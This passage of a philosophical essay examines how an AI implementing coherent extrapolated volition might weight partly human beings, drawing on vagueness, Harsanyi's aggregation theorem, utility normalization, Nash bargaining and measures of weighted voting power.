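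Under Bostrom's parliamentary model, each hypothesis about who counts would get a share of the delegates equal to its credence. If either all the programs count or none do, the hypothesis that they count gets one delegate in a million, however many programs there are. If the delegates don't bargain, the result is the same as averaging the shares. This keeps the programs from swamping everyone else, but if they do count, a trillion humans share a millionth of the influence. When each being's membership is a separate question, the number of hypotheses also grows exponentially, so 300 hybrids allow 2^300 possible electorates. And if the delegates bargain with a lottery as the fallback, Cederborg's objection applies again, because even a tiny chance of control gives bargaining power to a delegate whose plans horrify everyone else.

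### Partial belief when no fact settles who is human

Ladak notes that acting on probabilities doesn't answer critics who think "sentience" is too poorly defined for anyone to determine, even in principle, whether a being has it. The same objection applies to the word "human". If no fact settles whether the woman is human after 800 operations, 0.2 can't be the probability that she is.

The philosopher Stephen Schiffer holds that there are two kinds of partial belief. MacFarlane, in *The Things We (Sorta Kinda) Believe*, explains them with a pair of coins. If someone is about to flip two fair coins, we should half-believe that the first will land heads and half-believe that the second will land tails, but believe only to degree 0.25 that both will happen. If one coin is borderline shiny and the other is borderline old, we may half-believe that the first is shiny and half-believe that the second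 is old, and it doesn't seem irrational to half-believe that both are true.

Schiffer calls the attitude towards the borderline coins vagueness-related partial belief. Someone with this attitude feels pulled both ways rather than guessing at a hidden fact. Wright (2006) makes the related point that someone with an ordinary partial belief thinks they are not in the best possible position to judge, but the designer with the complete surgical record has no reason to think so.

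Schiffer's degrees of belief don't follow the rules of probability, which is awkward for any method that averages over possible electorates. In an adaptation of one of MacFarlane's examples, Nora and Omar are borderline humans, and Nora has more living tissue. The designer believes to degree 0.5 that Nora is human and to degree 0.4 that Omar is. Schiffer's rule for "and" takes the lower of two degrees, so the designer believes to degree 0.4 that both are human. But the designer must also believe to degree 0.4 that Omar is human and Nora isn't, which is absurd if living tissue is what matters. The degrees for the four possible electorates add up to 1.8 instead of 1, so they can't be used as chances in a lottery.

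MacFarlane also constructs a case that mixes vagueness with ordinary uncertainty, in which Schiffer's numbers add up to 0.97 when they should add up to 1. He still finds the distinction between the two kinds of belief compelling but thinks it needs better rules.

In *Decision-Making Under Indeterminacy*, J. Robert G. Williams (2014) avoids these problems by considering all the acceptable ways of making a vague word precise, which he calls sharpenings. For the woman's operations, each sharpening of "human" puts the cut-off at a particular operation. If the cut-offs are spread evenly over the series, 20% of the sharpenings still count her as human after 800 operations. No sharpening based on living tissue counts Omar as human but not Nora, and the proportions behave like probabilities. If 300 hybrids are exactly alike, each sharpening counts all of them or none, so averaging their share over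 the sharpenings gives 15% again.

### Choosing a boundary at random

But Williams doesn't think we should average over sharpenings. He illustrates this with the Cabinet, an imaginary machine invented by the philosopher Peter van Inwagen. Alpha enters it and someone called Omega comes out, but no fact settles whether they are the same person. Alpha cares only about himself. He can spend his money on a party before he goes in or invest it so that Omega becomes rich.

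| | If Alpha is Omega | If Alpha is not Omega |
|---|---|---|
| Invest | 100 | −100 |
| Don't invest | 10 | −90 |

If Alpha had a 50% chance of surviving, investing would have an expected utility of 0 and not investing would have one of −40, so he should invest. But here there is no fact for him to be uncertain about. Williams explores the rule that an act is permissible if it is best on at least one sharpening, which allows Alpha to do either. He adds that Alpha should choose at random, with chances that match the proportions of the sharpenings.

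Fractional weights can break this rule. In this invented example, the AI chooses between three outcomes. Baseline humans get total utilities of 10, 0 and 8 from them, and hybrids get 0, 30 and 15 before weighting.

| Weight of each hybrid | Outcome A | Outcome B | Outcome C | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 0 | 8 | A |
| 0.2 | 10 | 6 | 11 | C |
| 1 | 10 | 30 | 23 | B |

Every sharpening gives the hybrids a weight of either 0 or 1, so C is never best. Under Williams's rule, the AI may choose A or B but not the compromise, C. A supporter of fractions can reply that C is nearly as good as A for baseline humans and much better for hybrids. This attractive reply fits better with the view that being human comes in degrees than with the view that no fact settles the matter. Williams connects weighing up the two cases with degrees of truth. He offers no conclusive argument against such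 weighing, and in *Indeterminate Oughts* he says that nobody can yet tell which approach to moral indeterminacy will be vindicated.

His rule also differs from drawing the electorate by lot. If Alpha lets a coin decide, his expected utility is 55 if he is Omega and −95 if he isn't. The best available figures are 100 and −90, so the coin is not the best option in either case and is not permissible. Williams wants Alpha to make up his mind arbitrarily, whereas designers who write a lottery into the AI would be choosing a gamble.

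Alpha also has to stick to his choice. If he invests and later sells back at half the price, he loses money whether or not he is Omega. Similarly, an AI that redrew the boundary of humanity for every decision might build homes for hybrids one year and demolish them the next. In *Time-Slice Epistemology and Action Under Indeterminacy*, Moss objects to Williams's theory because she thinks rationality makes no demands that are essentially about consistency over time, and she proposes alternatives.

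### Whose credence to use, and when

The probability has to be someone's credence. The designers could use their own, but then they would be deciding for everyone. They could also average several people's credences, but then they would have to decide whose to include.

In the example with 100 baseline humans and 300 hybrids, suppose that baseline humans have an average credence of 0.1 that hybrids count, and hybrids have an average of 0.95. An equal average of all 400 gives about 0.74. A designer might think it fair to weight each hybrid's opinion by the current credence that hybrids count. If the designer starts from the baseline average of 0.1 and repeats the calculation, the credence rises to 0.30, then to 0.50, and eventually settles at two thirds, even though no baseline human has changed their mind. A larger group of equally confident hybrids would push the final credence closer to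 0.95.

Confidence of this kind is weak evidence. The program on the old server might insist that it was human because a company had trained it to. But baseline humans have an interest in the answer too. Sebo ends his book by imagining a future in which digital minds hold power and are unsure whether biological minds matter. Baseline humans who would want more than a fifth of a vote in that future have some reason to doubt the rule that gives hybrids a fifth.

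The timing matters because extrapolation can remove ignorance but not vagueness. Suppose today's credence of 0.2 reflects ignorance about how the engineer's modules work. Once the extrapolated humans know, the credence might rise to 1 or fall to 0, and a permanent weight of 0.2 would be wrong either way. It would be better to write the rule into the AI and let it update the weight. Birch similarly wants panels to revisit their decisions when significant new evidence appears, though he also warns against leaving a question open indefinitely.

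Adam Elga pointed out that waiting creates a puzzle for Williams. Suppose someone offers Alpha a few dollars to wait five minutes before deciding. He should obviously accept. But he knows that he will then choose at random, so waiting is worth 56 if he is Omega and −94 if he isn't, and in both cases he could do better by choosing now. Williams agrees that Alpha should wait, and tries several repairs. In one, Alpha calculates the value of waiting on each sharpening as if he will later choose by that same sharpening, which raises the figures to 101 and −89.

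The designers have a better reason to wait than Alpha does, since they may learn something. If the extrapolated humans still answered 0.2 after learning every relevant fact, their answer could no longer reflect ordinary uncertainty about hybrids. The AI would then need a rule for borderline cases, which the designers could not get by collecting more evidence.

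## Comparing strength of preference between humans and hybrids

A designer might give a hybrid a weight of 0.5 because it seems half human, or because the credence that it is human is one half. The designer must still decide how to scale the hybrid's utilities relative to those of humans before the AI halves them. Utilities have no natural unit, and doubling the hybrid's utilities would cancel the weight in the weighted sum.

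### Half of an arbitrary number

Suppose the AI is rebuilding a city for one human and one hybrid. Outcome A suits the human, C suits the hybrid, and B is a mixture of A and C. The hybrid's weight is 0.5, a number invented for this example.

| Outcome | Human | Hybrid | Weighted total | Weighted total with the hybrid's scale doubled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 0.5 | 0.85 | 1.1 |
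| C | 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |

At a weight of 0.5, the AI chooses A if the hybrid's utilities run from 0 to 1, and B if they run from 0 to 2. The hybrid's preferences are the same in both cases, so it would make the same choices if it had the city to itself. On the first scale, the AI chooses A at any weight below 0.8, B between 0.8 and 1.2, and C above 1.2. A weight of 0.5 therefore doesn't determine which city the AI should build until someone chooses the scale.

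Each being's numbers do have meaning on their own. They come from the being's choices between lotteries, through a method that John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern developed in the 1940s. The human's 0.6 for B means that she is indifferent between getting B for certain and a lottery with a 60% chance of A and a 40% chance of C. Multiplying all her utilities by ten, or adding ten to each, would not change any of her choices. Adding ten doesn't affect the AI's choice either, because it raises every outcome's total by the same amount, but multiplying by ten gives her ten times the influence on that choice. The economist John Harsanyi makes the same distinction in *Interpersonal Utility Comparisons* (2008). Adding people's utilities requires a common unit for their gains and losses, but not a common zero.

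### Harsanyi's aggregation theorem

Harsanyi also gave the best-known argument for adding utilities in the first place, in his 1955 article *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility*. His aggregation theorem is about a fixed population and a set of lotteries over outcomes. Greaves, in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*, states it with three assumptions:

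1. Each member ranks lotteries by expected utility, which is the average utility of the outcomes, weighted by their probabilities.
2. The overall ranking, which in CEV would be the AI's, also follows expected utility theory.
3. If every member finds one lottery at least as good as another, so does the overall ranking. If at least one of them also finds it strictly better, the overall ranking puts it strictly higher.

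A weighted sum of the members' utilities, with every weight above zero, can therefore represent the overall ranking. The sum may also include a constant, which does not affect the choice.

A coin toss shows roughly why this is true. By the third assumption, overall utility can depend only on the members' utilities. Suppose the AI tosses a fair coin to choose between two cities. Each member's utility for the toss is halfway between their utilities for the two cities, and the overall utility of the toss must also be halfway between the overall utilities of the two cities. A rule for combining utilities that always preserves halfway points has to be a weighted sum plus a constant.

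Shulman and Bostrom (2020) point out in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds* that the theorem supports the form of the sum but not any particular weights. Greaves writes the formula without weights, because she can choose each member's utility scale to include the weight. Giving a hybrid a weight of 0.5 is equivalent to giving it a weight of 1 and halving its utilities.

The theorem rules out a weight of 0 for a hybrid that belongs to the population. Suppose two outcomes differ only in whether the hybrid's modules keep running, and only the hybrid cares which one happens. If its weight were 0, the AI would be indifferent between them, which violates the third assumption. But the theorem takes the population as given, so it can't help a designer decide whether to include the hybrid.

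Harsanyi's theorem also takes everyone's preferences as given, but the designers of CEV must choose a rule before the AI has extrapolated anyone's volition. Mongin (1994) proved a similar theorem for rules that cover many possible sets of preferences, which is closer to what the designers need.

Critics have attacked all three assumptions. Greaves mentions an objection to the third from Mongin and d'Aspremont, who think we should defer to people's tastes but not to their factual beliefs. Two people might both welcome a gamble only because each is wrong about the odds. This is less of a problem for CEV, because the extrapolated people would know what the AI knows.

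### The objection from Sen and Weymark

Harsanyi took his theorem to support utilitarianism, the view that we should maximise the sum of people's well-being. Amartya Sen and John Weymark object that the numbers the theorem adds up may not measure well-being. The numbers come from choices between lotteries, so they may partly reflect how someone feels about taking risks.

This could change the result in the city. Suppose the hybrid becomes much more cautious and would now give up B for a gamble between A and C only if C were at least 90% likely, so it values B at 0.9. With the hybrid weighted at 0.5, B now totals 1.05 and beats A, even though the hybrid may get no more out of living in the mixed city than before.

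According to Fleurbaey and Mongin (2015), economists who already rejected utilitarianism tended to accept Sen's criticism without examining it, while those who worked with utilitarian models made little effort to answer it. The criticism's popularity is therefore weak evidence that it is right. In *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism* (2005), Weymark accepts that Broome and Risse identified a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, although he doesn't accept their proposal as a whole.

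Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that, before decision theory, nobody had settled what it meant for one improvement in someone's life to be exactly twice as large as another. She concludes that Harsanyi was free to use lotteries to make "well-being" precise, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup".

Greaves's defence seems good enough for CEV, which aims to follow people's wishes and doesn't have to show that it is maximising well-being. But her defence only concerns the scale within one life. She treats comparisons between people as a separate matter, and a designer needs those comparisons to weight a hybrid against a human.

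### Range and variance normalization

Normalization puts different beings' utilities on a common scale. The simplest kind is range normalization, which gives each being's worst outcome a utility of 0 and its best a utility of 1. In the city, this would undo the doubling of the hybrid's scale, so the AI would choose A whichever scale the designer had first used.

Sen objected that other rules look just as fair, such as setting the worst outcome to 0 and making each person's utilities add up to 1. In *Statistical normalization methods in interpersonal and intertheoretic comparisons*, Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord (2020) judge rules by whether they give everyone an equal say, and they tentatively favour variance normalization. This rule stretches or shrinks each being's utilities until everyone has the same variance, which is the average squared distance from the mean. The human and the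 hybrid in the city both have a standard deviation (the square root of the variance) of about 0.41, so the AI would again choose A.

The two methods can give different results because range normalization uses only the best and worst outcomes. Suppose there are ten possible outcomes. The human finds one wonderful (1), one terrible (0) and eight middling (0.5). The hybrid cares only about whether its modules keep running, so it gives five outcomes a 1 and five a 0. Both ranges are equal, so range normalization changes nothing. But the standard deviations are 0.22 for the human and 0.5 for the hybrid, so variance normalization shrinks the hybrid's utilities to about 45% of their size relative to the human's.

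Now the AI must choose between the human's wonderful outcome, with the modules off, and a middling outcome with the modules on. If the hybrid has full weight, range normalization gives the wonderful outcome a total of 1 and the middling outcome 1.5, so the modules stay on. Variance normalization gives totals of 1 and 0.95, so the human gets her wonderful outcome.

Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord think range normalization gives too much influence to anyone who sorts outcomes into two classes. Their example is about moral theories. Sophie is 99% confident in a form of utilitarianism whose best and worst possible outcomes are ten billion happy lives and ten billion lives of agony. She is 1% confident in an absolute ban on lying. She could save her family from a murderer by lying. Range normalization makes lying as bad on the second theory as ten billion lives of agony are on the first, so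 she must tell the truth, even if her confidence in the ban is only 0.000001%.

They also give a geometric argument for variance normalization. If there are two outcomes, a being's utilities for them are the coordinates of a point on a graph. Points on the diagonal represent indifference, which has no influence on the choice, and a being has more say the farther its point is from the diagonal. Variance normalization gives everyone an equal say by putting all the points at the same distance. This depends on measuring distance in a straight line. If distance means the gap between a being's utilities for the best and worst outcomes, the same argument leads to range normalization.

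Variance normalization also depends on the list of outcomes. If the modules stop in one outcome out of a hundred rather than in half, the hybrid's standard deviation falls from 0.5 to about 0.1, and after normalization its wish to keep the modules running counts about five times as much. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord weight outcomes by how likely they seemed before any evidence came in, but in CEV someone would have to choose those starting probabilities.

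The designer must also decide whether to normalize each decision separately or all decisions together. Normalizing separately would give the engineer with artificial modules the same stake in preserving cathedrals as in keeping his modules. It can also make the AI's choices cyclic. When there are only two outcomes, range normalization gives each person's preferred outcome a 1 and the other a 0, so adding the scores amounts to counting votes. If Ana ranks three outcomes A, B, C, Ben ranks them B, C, A, and a hybrid with a full weight ranks them C, A, B, then in two-way decisions A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, each by two to one. Normalizing over all decisions together avoids this and lets the engineer care more about some decisions than others, but the AI would need to know how much he cares about every choice it might face, relative to the others.

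### Weighted Nash bargaining

Another method does not need a common scale at all. The mathematician John Nash proposed that bargainers should choose the outcome with the largest product of their gains, where a gain is the difference between a bargainer's utility from the deal and their utility if talks fail. In the weighted version, each gain is raised to the power of the bargainer's weight. With a weight of 0.5 for the hybrid, the AI maximises

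(human's gain) × (hybrid's gain)^0.5

where the power of 0.5 is a square root. Doubling the hybrid's scale multiplies every product by the square root of 2, so the choice stays the same.

Suppose the human and the hybrid would each have a utility of 0 if talks failed, and the AI may offer lotteries over the three cities. Choosing A gives a product of 0 because the hybrid gains nothing. Choosing B gives 0.6 × √0.5, or about 0.424. The best option is a lottery that gives B a probability of 5/6 and A a probability of 1/6. The human's expected utility is then 0.667 and the hybrid's is 0.417, for a product of about 0.430. If the hybrid had full weight, the AI would choose B with certainty.

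A hybrid with half the bargaining weight gets 0.417 instead of 0.5, while in the original weighted sum it got nothing. The online post *Intertheoretic utility comparison* helps explain this by treating Nash bargaining as a collective normalization, in which each party's scale depends on everyone's preferences. The lottery is the best deal where a weighted sum would be tied between A and B, which in the city happens when the hybrid has a weight of 0.8 in the sum. Half the bargaining weight therefore gives the hybrid much more here than half the weight in the sum, although the relation would be different with other preferences.

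Nash bargaining violates Harsanyi's second assumption. It ranks the lottery above both A for certain and B for certain, but an AI that followed expected utility theory could never strictly prefer a lottery to all of its possible outcomes. A supporter can answer that giving the hybrid a good chance of B is fairer than giving one party everything. That is reasonable, but a designer who accepts it can't also use Harsanyi's theorem to justify the AI's rule.

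### What happens if talks fail

The fallback, which is what happens if the human and the hybrid fail to agree, can matter more than the hybrid's weight. The next table keeps that weight at 0.5 and changes only the fallback.

| If talks fail | Human's utility | Hybrid's utility | Deal |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither gets anything of value | 0 | 0 | B with probability 5/6, A with 1/6 |
| A lottery picks a dictator, with the human twice as likely to win | 0.67 | 0.33 | B with probability 0.72, A with 0.28 |
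| The hybrid can live fairly well on its own | 0 | 0.4 | B with probability 0.8, C with 0.2 |
| Someone switches the hybrid off | 0 | −1 | A for certain |

A hybrid that can manage on its own gets an expected utility of 0.6, which is more than the 0.5 it would get with a full weight and a fallback of 0. A hybrid that someone would switch off accepts A, its least favourite city, because A is still much better for it than being switched off, which has a utility of −1. A full weight wouldn't help it much, because it would then get B with a probability of only 0.25, and otherwise A.

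The designer therefore has to choose the fallback as carefully as the weight. A short calculation shows how strong Cederborg's objection to picking a dictator by lottery is, even though a lottery might look fair because everyone gets a chance.

Suppose 99 participants share the same values and one wants to create a hell for the others. The 99 value the best future at 1, a future that gives them nothing at 0, and hell at −100. If each of the 100 participants has an equal chance of becoming dictator, the 99 can expect

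0.99 × 1 + 0.01 × (−100) = −0.01

They would be slightly better off with nothing. The remaining participant can therefore demand all the world's resources in return for not harming them.

A smaller weight would weaken the threat but not remove it. If the would-be tormentor had half a share in the lottery, the others' expected utility would be about 0.49. But if they rated the hell twice as bad, at −200, it would fall back to −0.01. Normalizing the tormentor's utilities doesn't help, because the threat comes from how the 99 compare hell with the best future, and they rate both on their own scale. In his note on Arbital, Yudkowsky considers Cederborg's objection more than enough reason not to start from a random dictator.

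The fallback could instead be the world as it would be without the AI. That choice would favour governments and rich people, who already do well, over an upload that depends on a company's server. Shulman and Bostrom warn that weights based on bargaining power come "perilously close" to letting might make right, and that they give no guidance to parties who want to help the vulnerable regardless of their power. A guaranteed minimum for everyone, such as secure housing and modules that keep running, would avoid both problems. But whoever set the minimum would decide much of the outcome before bargaining began.

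### Beings who gain far more than humans

Shulman and Bostrom use the term "super-beneficiary" for a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. The term replaces the philosopher Robert Nozick's "utility monster", an imaginary creature that gains so much from other people's sacrifices that utilitarianism seems to require sacrificing everyone to it. They think digital minds could become super-beneficiaries in several ways. A digital mind might live thousands of subjective years in one calendar year, feel pleasures as intense as the worst human pains, or need very few resources. The energy that keeps one human alive for a month might sustain ten digital minds for a year.

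Hybrids and uploads could share some of these advantages. Suppose the AI is dividing a supply of energy between one human and one hybrid with a weight of 0.5. The whole supply would give the human 1 unit of utility or the hybrid 1,000, on a scale that measures both correctly. Each gains utility in proportion to the energy they receive.

| Method | Human's share | Hybrid's share |
|---|---|---|
| Weighted sum on the correct scale | none | all |
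| Weighted sum after range or variance normalization | all | none |
| Weighted Nash bargaining, with both at 0 if talks fail | two thirds | one third |

On the correct scale, halving the hybrid's 1,000 leaves 500, so the weight doesn't change the outcome. The weight would have to be below 0.001 to save the human. After normalization, the calculation no longer reflects the hybrid's greater ability to benefit, so the weight of 0.5 alone decides the outcome. Under Nash bargaining, the hybrid would get a third of the energy whether its gain was 1,000 or 1,000,000.

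A being can also have an unusually wide range of preferences instead of unusually strong ones. Suppose there are 100 possible outcomes, and a human and a hybrid both spread 99 of them evenly between 0 and 1. The human values the last outcome at 1, but the hybrid values it at 100 because it brings a bliss that no human can feel. Range normalization shrinks all the hybrid's everyday preferences to a hundredth of the human's. Variance normalization is milder because the blissful outcome is only one of the 100, but it still shrinks them to about 3%. The hybrid would lose nearly all its influence over ordinary matters because it was capable of one extraordinary experience. Under Nash bargaining, the bliss has no effect unless the AI can offer it.

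The energy example may overstate the conflict, because people usually gain less from additional resources the more they already have. Shulman and Bostrom compare three policies: giving all resources to humans, giving all to super-beneficiaries, or giving 99.99% to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Advanced technology could create so much wealth that ordinary humans might find the third policy at least 90% as good as getting everything.

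If we take 90% as the figure, the third policy is worth 0.9 to the humans and 0.9999 to the super-beneficiaries, with each side's utilities on a scale from 0 to 1. If the super-beneficiaries have weight w, the third policy totals 0.9 + 0.9999w, the humans' favourite totals 1, and the super-beneficiaries' favourite totals w. The third policy has the highest total at every weight from just over 0.1 to just under 9,000. When a compromise like this exists, a designer doesn't need to settle whether the weight should be 0.5 or 1, or even whether the super-beneficiaries' preferences are a thousand times as strong as the humans'.

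A compromise that satisfies both humans and hybrids won't exist for every decision. If many humans wanted a universe without any hybrids, a small share of the resources would not satisfy them.

### Discounting the same being twice

Suppose the engineer wants everything four times as strongly as a baseline human. Normalization scales each of his preferences to a quarter of its strength. If the designer then gives him a weight of 0.5 for being partly human, each one counts at an eighth of its strength. This might discount him twice, depending on what the normalization is for. Cotton-Barratt, MacAskill and Ord describe three possible purposes.

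Normalization could express the belief that everyone's preferences are equally strong. In that case, the engineer's preferences seemed intense only because of the scale, so normalizing takes nothing away from him and the weight of 0.5 is the only discount. Or there might be no fact about whose preferences are stronger, and so no true strength for normalization to reduce. Normalization would then just be a convention that lets the AI add preferences up.

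The third possibility is that the engineer's preferences really are stronger, but the designer thinks it unfair for anyone to have so much influence. Normalization then counts his preferences as weaker than they are. If the designer also chose the weight of 0.5 to stop beings with intense wishes from dominating humans, the engineer's influence is reduced twice for the same reason. A designer with this worry should normalize his preferences and then give him a weight of 1.

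The designer might have a separate reason for the weight, such as believing that the engineer is only half a member of humanity. Bostrom and Shulman likewise treat the strength of a being's interests and its moral status as different grounds for a claim. Applying two discounts for two reasons is at least consistent, but the designer would still have to defend the belief about membership. That would be harder if the only evidence that the engineer was half human was the strength of his preferences.

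A hybrid can be discounted twice in this way even if its preferences are as intense as a human's. In the example with ten outcomes, variance normalization shrank the hybrid's utilities to 45% because the hybrid cared about only one thing. A weight of 0.5 would then reduce them to about 22%.

Normalization increases the influence of beings with very weak or simple preferences. Shulman and Bostrom point out that methods based on an equal say might give a digital thermostat the same influence as a complex mind. They also object that such methods ignore emotion, which we normally use to judge how much someone wants something. A low weight for the thermostat would correct for the influence it gained from normalization. But that weight would have to depend on the complexity of its mind, and the engineer's mind would be at least as complex as a baseline human's.

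Normalization also does not limit what a large number of beings can claim together. *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, an online commentary, objects that Shulman and Bostrom fail to distinguish one being that outweighs a human from many beings that do so collectively. Normalization deals only with the first case, so a million uploads with ordinary preferences would still have a million equal shares.

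### Whether extrapolation could supply the comparison

A defender of CEV might reply that designers don't need to choose a scale, because the AI could find out how strongly each being wants things. Harsanyi's own account gives this reply some support. He starts with someone who has a spare ticket to a Mozart concert and wonders which friend would enjoy it most. The friends' enjoyment would differ because of their genes, education and experience. Someone who knew all these factors, and the psychological laws that connect them to enjoyment, could use a single formula to calculate how much each friend would gain. Harsanyi calls this formula an extended utility function and admits that we know very little about it, but an AI that could extrapolate a person's volition would know far more.

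Many partly human beings used to be baseline humans, so they also offer a comparison that strangers don't. The woman whose surgeons replace her brain in small steps makes the same choices after each operation, and if Chalmers is right, her feelings don't change either. The AI would then have no reason to change her scale at any point, so the scale that was right before the first operation should still be right after the last. The AI could likewise use the teacher's scale for a faithful upload. The engineer remembers how much he wanted things before he had his modules, and the AI could compare his earlier and later selves.

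This works less well for the wishes that the modules created. Harsanyi thought some comparisons might be impossible even between humans. For example, admirers of an obscure kind of abstract art may claim to enjoy it enormously, and an outsider can't tell whether they are deceiving themselves. The AI could probably settle that case by examining their brains. But psychological laws that hold for brains may not hold for artificial modules, and a company could have trained a module to produce every outward sign of an overwhelming desire.

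The strength of a preference may also have no precise meaning across different kinds of mind, in which case the AI couldn't discover it by learning more. Even one mind's preferences might not fit on a single scale. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) argues that a person's values may be incommensurable, meaning that no common measure exists for trading one against another. It also argues that a rational agent doesn't have to follow expected utility theory. If this is right, some extrapolated volitions would not have the utilities that Harsanyi's first assumption requires.

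The extrapolated humans and hybrids could instead choose a scale together. If they agreed, the AI could use it. If they disagreed, the AI would need weights to combine their opinions about the scale, and choosing those weights would raise the original problem again.

Extrapolated people might not need to agree completely, however. If the hybrid in the city has a full weight, B wins as long as one unit on the hybrid's scale is worth between 0.8 and 1.2 units on the human's. If the hybrid has a weight of 0.5, A wins at any value below 1.6. Agreeing that the value is close to 1 would therefore settle the choice at either weight, though they would still have to decide which weight to use.

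## How weights become influence and where outcomes jump

Once a hybrid's utilities are on the same scale as a human's, the AI can multiply them by a weight of 0.5, but this doesn't necessarily give the hybrid half a human's influence. In a small majority vote, half a vote can have as much influence as a full one, while under a two-thirds rule it can have none. In a weighted sum, a tiny change in the weight can switch the AI from one outcome to another, and the hybrid may lose almost everything it wanted.

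### Counting decisive votes

Lionel Penrose, a British scientist, proposed the first measure of voting power in 1946. According to Felsenthal and Machover's *A Priori Voting Power* (2003), he reasoned that a powerful voter should be on the winning side more often than a weak one. But even a voter with no influence is on the winning side half the time by luck. Penrose therefore doubled the voter's success rate and subtracted 1, so a voter with no influence scores 0 and a dictator scores 1.

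Penrose's score is also the probability that a voter is decisive when everyone votes yes or no by tossing a coin. A voter is decisive if changing its vote would change the result.

Most writers on voting overlooked Penrose's work, and the American lawyer John Banzhaf arrived at much the same idea in 1965. To calculate the Banzhaf index, we list every way the voters could divide into yes and no and count the divisions in which each voter is decisive. A voter's index is that voter's count divided by the sum of all voters' counts, so the indices add up to 1. Felsenthal and Machover warn that the index only compares voters under the same rule. Comparing different rules requires Penrose's score.

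### Two humans and a hybrid

Suppose Ana and Ben have one vote each and a hybrid has w votes. A proposal passes if it gets more than half of all the votes, which means more than 1 + w/2. If w is above 0 and below 2, any two of the three can pass a proposal and nobody can pass one alone. Each of them, including the hybrid, is therefore decisive whenever the other two disagree.

| Hybrid's weight | Divisions in which Ana is decisive (same for Ben) | Divisions in which the hybrid is decisive | Hybrid's Banzhaf index |
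|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4 of 8 | 0 of 8 | 0 |
| Above 0 and below 2 | 4 of 8 | 4 of 8 | 1/3 |
| 2 | 2 of 8 | 6 of 8 | 3/5 |
| Above 2 | 0 of 8 | 8 of 8 | 1 |

A designer who cuts the hybrid's weight from 1 to 0.01 leaves its power unchanged, but cutting the weight to 0 removes that power entirely.

Changing the voting rule moves the jump. Suppose a proposal needs at least two thirds of the weighted vote. If the hybrid's weight is below 1, Ana and Ben can pass the proposal together, but the hybrid can't pass it with only one of them, so the hybrid is never decisive. At a weight of exactly 1, all three have equal power again, and just above 1, nothing can pass without the hybrid. A weight of 0.5 therefore gives the hybrid as much power as Ana or Ben under a simple majority, but none under a two-thirds rule.

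### Luxembourg and Nassau County

The six founding members of the European Economic Community made a similar mistake in their Council of Ministers. From 1958, France, Germany and Italy had four votes each, Belgium and the Netherlands had two each, and Luxembourg had one. A decision needed 12 of the 17 votes. Luxembourg could change the result only if the other yes votes totalled exactly 11, which was impossible because every other country had an even number of votes. By Felsenthal and Machover's count, France was on the winning side in 42 of the 64 possible divisions, Belgium in 38, and Luxembourg in 32, the same number as would be expected by chance.

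*Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* (2018) shows that this familiar story is incomplete. The rule applied only when the Council acted on a proposal from the European Commission, the Community's executive. On other weighted votes, at least four of the six countries also had to agree. France, Germany and Italy had the necessary 12 votes but were only three countries, so they needed a fourth, which could be Luxembourg. Many other decisions required unanimity until the end of 1965, according to CVCE (2006), a research centre on European history, which gave Luxembourg a veto.

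Luxembourg could also have formed a bloc with its close allies, Belgium and the Netherlands. If the three had settled their position by majority and cast their five votes together, Luxembourg would have been decisive whenever the other two disagreed and the bloc's votes could change the outcome. *Luxembourg in the Early Days of the EEC* puts the chance of this at 0.1875, the same as for Belgium and the Netherlands. Belgium's chance was already 0.1875 without the bloc, so it would have lost no voting power by including Luxembourg. A hybrid whose fraction of a vote gave it no power might likewise gain some by allying with humans, but only if they were willing.

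Nassau County, near New York City, had a more extreme case. In 1964 the six supervisors on its board had 31, 31, 28, 21, 2 and 2 votes, and a motion needed 58. Any two of the three supervisors with the most votes could pass a motion, but none of those three could pass one with only the other three supervisors, because even 31 + 21 + 2 + 2 is 56. The other three held more than a fifth of the votes between them but were never decisive, so the supervisor with 21 votes had no more power than those with two.

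In a 1965 article summarised in Macmillan's *Suggested Readings*, Banzhaf used his index to argue that Nassau's system was unfair. New York judges took up the idea that a legislator's power depends on the mathematical possibility of casting a decisive vote. In *Franklin v. Mandeville* (on CounselStack), an appeal court mentioned this test but didn't need to apply it to Nassau's plan, which it had already found invalid for another reason. According to an opinion on Leagle, a later court held that the county's weighted voting violated the constitutional guarantee of equal protection, and the county had to act on that ruling in 1994.

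Both bodies had only six members, so people could have checked their weights by hand. Such a mistake would be harder to notice if an AI were weighting and combining billions of volitions, although a larger electorate also makes the mistake less likely.

### When power follows weight

Penrose argued in 1952 that power becomes nearly proportional to weight when there are many voters and each has only a small share of the votes. His approximation is

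power ≈ weight × √(2/(πS))

where S is the sum of everyone's squared weights. S is the same for every voter, so someone with half the weight has about half the power.

The approximation can fail even in very large electorates. Lindner and Machover (2003), in *L S Penrose's limit theorem*, describe a majority vote with one light voter and any number of equal, heavier voters. The light voter has as much power as each of the others if their number is even, and none if it is odd. Ana, Ben and the hybrid are the smallest even example. With 100 humans, a lone hybrid with any fraction of a vote has a full vote's power because it can break a tie, but with 101 it has none because the humans can't tie. One human birth or death could therefore remove or restore the hybrid's power.

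Fractional weights work as intended when there are many hybrids. The next table shows a hybrid's chance of being decisive as a share of a human's chance. It uses invented numbers and assumes that each hybrid has a weight of 0.1 and that everyone votes independently.

| Number of hybrids | With 100 humans | With 101 humans |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0 |
| 20 | 0.18 | 0.03 |
| 200 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

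Two hybrids among 100 humans each have half a human's power at any weight above 0 and below 1. A draw fails, so when the humans tie, the proposal passes only if both hybrids vote yes, and each hybrid's vote matters only if the other votes yes. With 200 hybrids, each one's power is close to its weight because their combined vote varies enough to fill the gaps between whole human votes.

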